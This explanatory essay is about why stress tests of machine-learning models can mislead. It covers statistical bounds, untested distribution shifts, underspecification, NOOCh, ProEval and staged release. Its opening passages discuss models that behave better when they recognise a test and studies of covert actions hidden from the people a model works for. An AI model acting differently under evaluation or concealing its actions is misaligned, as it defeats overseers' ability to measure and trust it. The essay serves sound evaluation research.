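Suppose one model breaks a rule in 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests and in 10% of all other tasks. If it recognises 80% of the test tasks, its measured rate is 2.8%. A second model breaks the rule in 6% of tasks, whether or not it recognises them as tests. If the limit is 5%, the first model passes and the second fails, even though the first will break the rule more often in use. The test therefore ranks the models in the wrong order and passes the wrong one, and a larger test of the same kind would reduce only the random error in the measured rates.

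The error can also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well leading models recognise tests, points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. The AI Security Institute warned that GPT-6 Astra may have recognised its simulated cybersecurity tasks. If it did, the rate of 29.2% could be too high or too low.

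Experiments confirm that a model's written statements about being tested can affect its behaviour, but the size of the effect varied between studies. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of covert actions, which a model conceals from the people it works for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that, in this study, adding or removing such statements in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. The paper also cites 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes in open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found at most small effects on their answers. The studies used different models and measured different behaviour, so a developer cannot assume that either result applies to a new model.

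The same paper also describes evidence that what a model learned about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely in tests, even when it never mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined models' internals as well as their output. It found that every model it examined distinguished evaluation from deployment in at least some of its layers, but this does not prove that the models act on the distinction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. A high score for recognition alone is therefore not a reason to discard a test result.

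Some developers measure test recognition from a model's statements and others from its internal activity, so the rates they report are hard to compare. For a deployment decision, it would be more useful to measure how much the model's behaviour changes when it no longer treats the situation as a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment of this kind by Hua and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. They could check that the adjustment worked because they knew how the model behaved outside tests. A company testing a new model does not know this, and an outside tester often has no access to the model's internals.

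*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results would have been unreliable. A company that makes such a test a condition of release needs to decide beforehand what it will do if the test produces neither a pass nor a fail.

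## Shifts that no one thought to test

A stress test that tracks performance in use well can still miss a failure, because it covers only the conditions its designers included. Testing a model on photographs with violet ink does not show how it will handle a lamp that the clinic installs next year. Testers can estimate a model's failure rate only for the conditions they sampled.

### What a clean result rules out

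If a model fails each trial with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 1% for 300 photographs.

The limit holds only for the distribution that the photographs came from. Suppose a share w of the photographs in use comes from a condition that the test left out. The failure rate in use can then be as high as

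(1 − w) × 3/n + w

because the model might fail on every photograph taken under that condition. With w = 10% and n = 300, this is 10.9%. A test with 30,000 clean results would still leave it just above 10%. Only photographs taken under the missing condition can lower it further.

A condition that the test includes too rarely causes a milder version of the same problem. If no kind of photograph is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most about 3c/n. Suppose photographs taken in dim light make up 2% of the 300 in the test but 20% of those in use. Then c is 10 and the limit rises from 1% to 10%, because the test contained only six dim photographs.

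### Combinations of conditions

Testers who know every relevant condition still face many combinations of conditions. Ten conditions with two values each, such as old or new camera, ink or no ink, and bright or dim light, make 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. A tester who starts from the standard setting and changes one condition at a time covers 11 of them, about 1%.

Six well-chosen combinations of the ten conditions are enough to test every setting of every pair, including a new camera in dim light. Faults that need three conditions at once are harder to find. The ten conditions form 120 groups of three with eight settings each, or 960 settings. Each combination covers 120 of these, one for each group, so six combinations miss at least a quarter. Random sampling may not help much either. If three conditions each occur independently in 10% of photographs, all three coincide in one photograph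 in 1,000, and a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of containing one.

Unusual conditions often have a common cause. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) describes electricity demand forecasting in Texas during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. Models with low error on held-out data had to forecast during record heating demand, frozen power generation and sensor failures, all within the same few days. A tester who treated these three conditions as independent and gave each a 1% chance on any day would have expected them to coincide once in a million days.

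### Two equal models and one small shift

A tester may also know what kind of shift to expect without knowing which version of it will harm a particular model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* demonstrates this with a neural network simple enough to analyse mathematically:

f(x) = θᵀ σ(Wx)

The input x is a list of d numbers. The network multiplies x by W, a matrix of fixed random weights, and σ sets negative results to zero. Training fits only θ, the weights that combine the results into a prediction. The correct answer is a linear function of x. If the network has more hidden units than training examples, many choices of θ fit every example exactly, and the pipeline returns the smallest such θ.

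D'Amour and colleagues compare two such networks with independently drawn random weights, W₀ and W. When the numbers of inputs, units and examples are all large, the networks have nearly the same expected error on ordinary data, but their predictions differ almost as much as that level of error allows. The researchers then choose a fixed vector x₀, much shorter than a typical input, that particularly increases the first network's error, and add it to every test input. This roughly triples the first network's expected squared error but hardly changes the second's. Simulations with 80-dimensional inputs, averaged over 50 random draws, agreed with the mathematical prediction.

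A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let each network have an ordinary squared error of 1, and suppose the shift adds an error of u · x₀, where the vector u describes the network's sensitivity. If the ordinary errors average zero, the expected squared error becomes

1 + (u · x₀)²

The first network's error triples if x₀ points along its vector u and is long enough to make (u · x₀)² equal 2. If the second network's vector has the same length but lies at an angle α to u, the second network's error becomes 1 + 2cos²α. Two random directions in 80 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cos²α of 1/80, so the second network's error rises by only about 2.5%.

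Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, derive a similar rule for linear classifiers. If an attacker moves every input a distance η in the direction that most harms one classifier, a second classifier's margin (how firmly it gives the correct answer) falls by η‖w‖cos α, where ‖w‖ is the length of the second classifier's weight vector and α is the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors.

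Even when two models have the same error on ordinary data, there is therefore no useful limit on how differently they respond to a small shift. No one could have written the right test before training, because the direction of the harmful shift depends on random weights that did not exist yet.

In practice, however, a shift rarely comes from someone who has studied the model's weights. In the simplified calculation, a shift of the same size in a random direction would raise the first network's error by only 2.5% on average. The shift caused by a new camera may be closer to this case than to the worst one, since the camera's makers knew nothing about the model. The worst-case result applies more directly where people want a model to fail, as in fraud detection. Even without an adversary, a shift can do great harm if it changes a cue that the model relies on, such as surgical ink. D'Amour and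 colleagues argue that similar effects occur in practical pipelines. Their evidence is the experiments with retrained models, since the mathematics covers only networks with fixed random weights and a linear target.

### When near-equal models stay near-equal

For some small shifts, Hsu and colleagues prove that good models remain good relative to the alternatives. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that the shift changes the distribution of inputs from D to D′ but not the relationship between inputs and labels. They measure the shift by its KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the old and new probabilities:

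KL(D‖D′) = E_D[ln(D(x) / D′(x))]

If this is at most ε²/8, every model within ε/2 of the lowest possible loss before the shift is within ε of the lowest possible loss after it.

Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2), which here is at most ε/4. The average of a loss between 0 and 1 can therefore change by at most ε/4. In the worst case, the model's loss rises by ε/4 and the lowest possible loss falls by ε/4, so the gap between them grows from ε/2 to ε.

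The theorem allows only very small shifts. For ε = 0.05, the KL divergence may be at most about 0.0003, and no event's probability may change by more than 1.25 percentage points. If 10% of photographs had ink before the shift, no more than about 10.8% may have it afterwards. The condition is stricter for inputs that never occurred before. If a new camera's photographs are clearly recognisable, they may make up only about 3 in every 10,000. The proof would work for up to 125 in 10,000, because it needs only the 1.25-point limit. A clinic that replaces its camera exceeds both figures on the first day. The retrained models in earlier experiments often scored within a point of each other, and for ε = 0.01 no event's probability may change by more than 0.25 points.

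The theorem also excludes changes in what the labels mean, such as a switch from new arrests to new offences. For linear regression, Hsu and colleagues do consider a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. They prove that if the change is small enough, some model is near-optimal both before and after it, but the model in use may not be that one.

Absolute accuracy may fall even when the theorem applies, because the theorem compares each model only with the best one available. Under the conditions above, the average fall is at most 1.25 points. That could still take a model from just above a threshold to just below it, and one small group of patients could suffer most of the extra errors.

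Hsu and colleagues also used small decision trees and four datasets to test how stable the near-equal set is when the data change. After they altered 6% of the examples, more than 80% of the models remained in the set. However, they had widened the tolerance by twice the altered share, or 12 points, so a model could remain in the set even if its accuracy fell well below the best model's.

This is consistent with the result for random networks, where the ordinary inputs lie on a sphere and the shift moves them to a second sphere that shares almost no points with the first. Each input moves only a short distance, but the KL divergence is infinite. A slightly brighter lamp could have a similar effect on a clinic's photographs. Each would look nearly the same as before, yet few could have been taken under the old lamp. A tester who hears that a shift is small should therefore ask whether that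 means the inputs moved only a little or their probabilities barely changed.

### Looking for untested conditions

Some unusual conditions are already present in existing data. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) describes a general way to find them. The tester takes extra information about each example, such as its date or background, writes a rule for what counts as unusual, and keeps only the test examples that satisfy the rule. Madras and Zemel used this method to build a suite called NOOCh from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions and labelled objects. *Towards Systematic Evaluation in Machine Learning through Automated Stress Test Creation*, a workshop abstract about the same suite, calls its contents naturally occurring stress tests.

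The first rule uses things that often appear with an object and fill more of the picture than the object does, such as grass around cows. It selects pictures of cows without grass and of grass without cows. The second rule compares a picture's captions with those of typical pictures of the object. Cows on pavement are unusual only under the first rule, because cows are still the subject of the picture. A giraffe in front of a few cows on a grassy field is unusual only under the second.

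The choice of rule affected which training method looked better. Madras and Zemel compared ordinary training with several alternatives, including Group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group of training examples has the highest loss. The table gives AUC on the unusual examples. Waterbirds is an older, partly artificial test made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds.

| Test | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
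|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.691 | 0.929 |
| NOOCh, first rule, average of 12 objects | 0.865 | 0.911 |
| NOOCh, second rule, average of 12 objects | 0.826 | 0.849 |
| Surfboards only, first rule | 0.939 | 0.960 |
| Surfboards only, second rule | 0.913 | 0.882 |

A developer who had seen only the Waterbirds result would expect far more from Group DRO than it delivered on natural photographs. For surfboards, the better method depends on the rule used to select unusual examples. Designers must still supply that rule and the labels it uses, and the collection must already contain the unusual condition. Madras and Zemel acknowledge that people will find some exceptions only by examining examples themselves.

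Constructed scenarios can go beyond the collected data. Zhao and colleagues propose them for forecasting. The tester takes a real series X with future values Y and applies a failure operator φ, whose settings Θ an expert can interpret. For electricity demand, Θ might include the height and duration of a surge and the share of sensors that fail. If the event affects only the inputs, the tester reports the error for each choice of settings:

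error(Θ) = E[L(f(φ(X; Θ)), Y) | Θ]

The tester can combine the settings to make a surge coincide with a sensor failure, and can increase either until the forecast becomes useless. Zhao and colleagues want every such benchmark to cover brief events in one series, disturbed relationships between several series, lasting changes, and failures that spread through a system. They concede that these four categories do not cover every possible failure. Their paper argues for the approach but contains no experiments, so it is unknown how many more failures such tests would find.

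One objection is that invented events are less realistic than historical ones. Zhao and colleagues reply that realism depends on an event's structure, and that documented disasters are too rare to provide enough test cases. This is a good reason to construct scenarios, but designers can only reproduce structures they have thought of. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, well-calibrated demand models made errors several times their usual size. In 2019, a forecaster could have simulated months of closed offices and occupied homes, but had little reason to.

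Automated search can find failures faster than unguided testing. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that uses a statistical model to predict how likely a language model is to fail on each question in a pool. It bases these predictions on earlier results, including those of other language models. The program then takes the questions with a high predicted chance of failure and picks those it is least certain about. A second language model uses them as examples to write new, harder questions on a topic that the program selects. The program updates its predictions after every answer.

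The table shows the share of newly written questions that the tested models, all from 2025, got wrong. In the unguided version, the second language model wrote questions without being given examples or topics.

| Model tested | Reasoning, guided | Reasoning, unguided | Mathematics, guided | Mathematics, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 67.8% | 20.5% | 57.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 44.2% | 15.2% | 42.5% | 12.1% |
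| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% | 30.3% | 20.7% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.6% | 8.3% | 20.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.9% | 5.1% | 16.8% | 3.2% |

The search usually found about three to five times as many failures. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash on reasoning questions, where the gain was under 3 points and another version of the guided search did worse than no guidance, at 26.0%. These percentages measure how efficient the search is, not failure rates in use, because the program deliberately looks for difficult questions.

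The language model that writes the questions also writes the reference answers, some of which may be wrong. Huang and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and found that it had answered 72 correctly. The tested model also got seven of the other eight wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, so the test would have missed those failures. The researchers conclude that the true failure rates are higher than the reported ones, but eight questions are weak evidence for this.

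The designers of such a search still choose the starting questions and decide what counts as a failure. A program that looks for wrong arithmetic answers will not report that a model revealed private data while solving the problem. The predictions also rely on weaknesses that models share, so the search may be less efficient at finding a fault that only one of several nearly equal copies has. Systems that act on their own are even harder to cover. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had acted in ways that an evaluation's designers had not planned for.

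### New sites, later dates and staged release

Data from a new place can contain conditions that nobody listed. Data from a new hospital, for example, reflect its own lamps, staff and patients, in the combinations that actually occur. Data collected later can likewise include changes over time that nobody listed. Miller and colleagues tested models on both kinds of data, using wildlife camera images from new places and satellite images from a later period.

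For finding unanticipated shifts, the number of hospitals tested matters more than the number of photographs. If a fault would appear at 10% of hospitals, a test at one new hospital has a 10% chance of finding it, even with 10,000 photographs. Testing at five randomly chosen hospitals raises the chance to 41%, and reaching 95% takes 29. The hospitals that agree to take part may also be better equipped than the rest. Testing on later data is limited too, because even the latest records cannot contain next year's changes.

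Developers can release a model in stages to limit the harm from faults that testing missed. Suppose a fault affects one patient in 5,000. A test on 300 patients has a 6% chance of including at least one such case. A first stage with 15,000 patients has a 95% chance of including one, and on average the fault will affect three of them. Releasing the model to a million patients at once would expose about 200 to the fault.

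These figures assume that staff notice every failure. If they notice one in ten, the first stage has only a 26% chance of revealing the fault. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 150,000 patients, of whom 30 would be affected. The stage also has to last long enough for the failures to show, and a month without complaints is weak evidence that no cancers were missed.

Hsu and colleagues note that institutions often discover faults through falling performance on recent data, unusual system behaviour, audits or complaints from experts. A hospital that kept several acceptable models can then switch to another one without waiting for retraining. How much this can help depends on how often the two models disagree on the affected cases:

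|error of new model − error of old model| ≤ share of cases on which they disagree

If the old model mislabels 40% of photographs with blue ink and the new one gives a different label on only 5% of those photographs, the new model will still mislabel at least 35%. In experiments with small decision trees, Hsu and colleagues attacked the best tree and found that the trees most different from it tended to keep the highest accuracy. This is a reason to keep acceptable models that differ from each other. Publishing them carries a privacy risk, however, because in the same study a more varied collection of trees made it easier to reconstruct the training data, which for a hospital would be patient records.

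### Turning incidents into tests

A replacement model can have the same fault as the old one, so the developer has to turn the failure into a test. The developer first saves the exact input and the model version and reproduces the failure, then changes one condition at a time to find the cause. If a model mistook a benign mole with blue ink beside it for a cancer, staff can crop out the ink, change its colour, or clean the skin and take another photograph.

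The new test should cover more than the original incident. Otherwise a developer could fix one case without removing the fault, as with the model that learned to ignore violet ink but not blue. The tester should also keep some of the new photographs private, to limit how far developers can tune their models to the test. The new test must then be run on every model the hospital keeps in reserve, including those that passed every earlier test.

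D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers learn to build tests for each application's requirements instead of relying on standard benchmarks. They cite language-processing researchers who propose revising test sets continually. Because results on different tests often correlate weakly, a model that passes all the old tests may well fail a new one.

Incident reports give a distorted picture of a model's faults, because some failures are much easier to notice than others. When a model mistakes a benign mole for cancer, a biopsy reveals the error within days or weeks, but a missed cancer usually takes much longer to discover. Tests built from incidents will therefore cover false alarms sooner and more thoroughly than missed cancers. A hospital can partly correct this by re-examining a random sample of the patients the model cleared.

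A test that comes from an incident is too late for the patients who were harmed in it, but if the hospital shares its record of the incident, other hospitals can test their own models for the same fault before anyone there is hurt.
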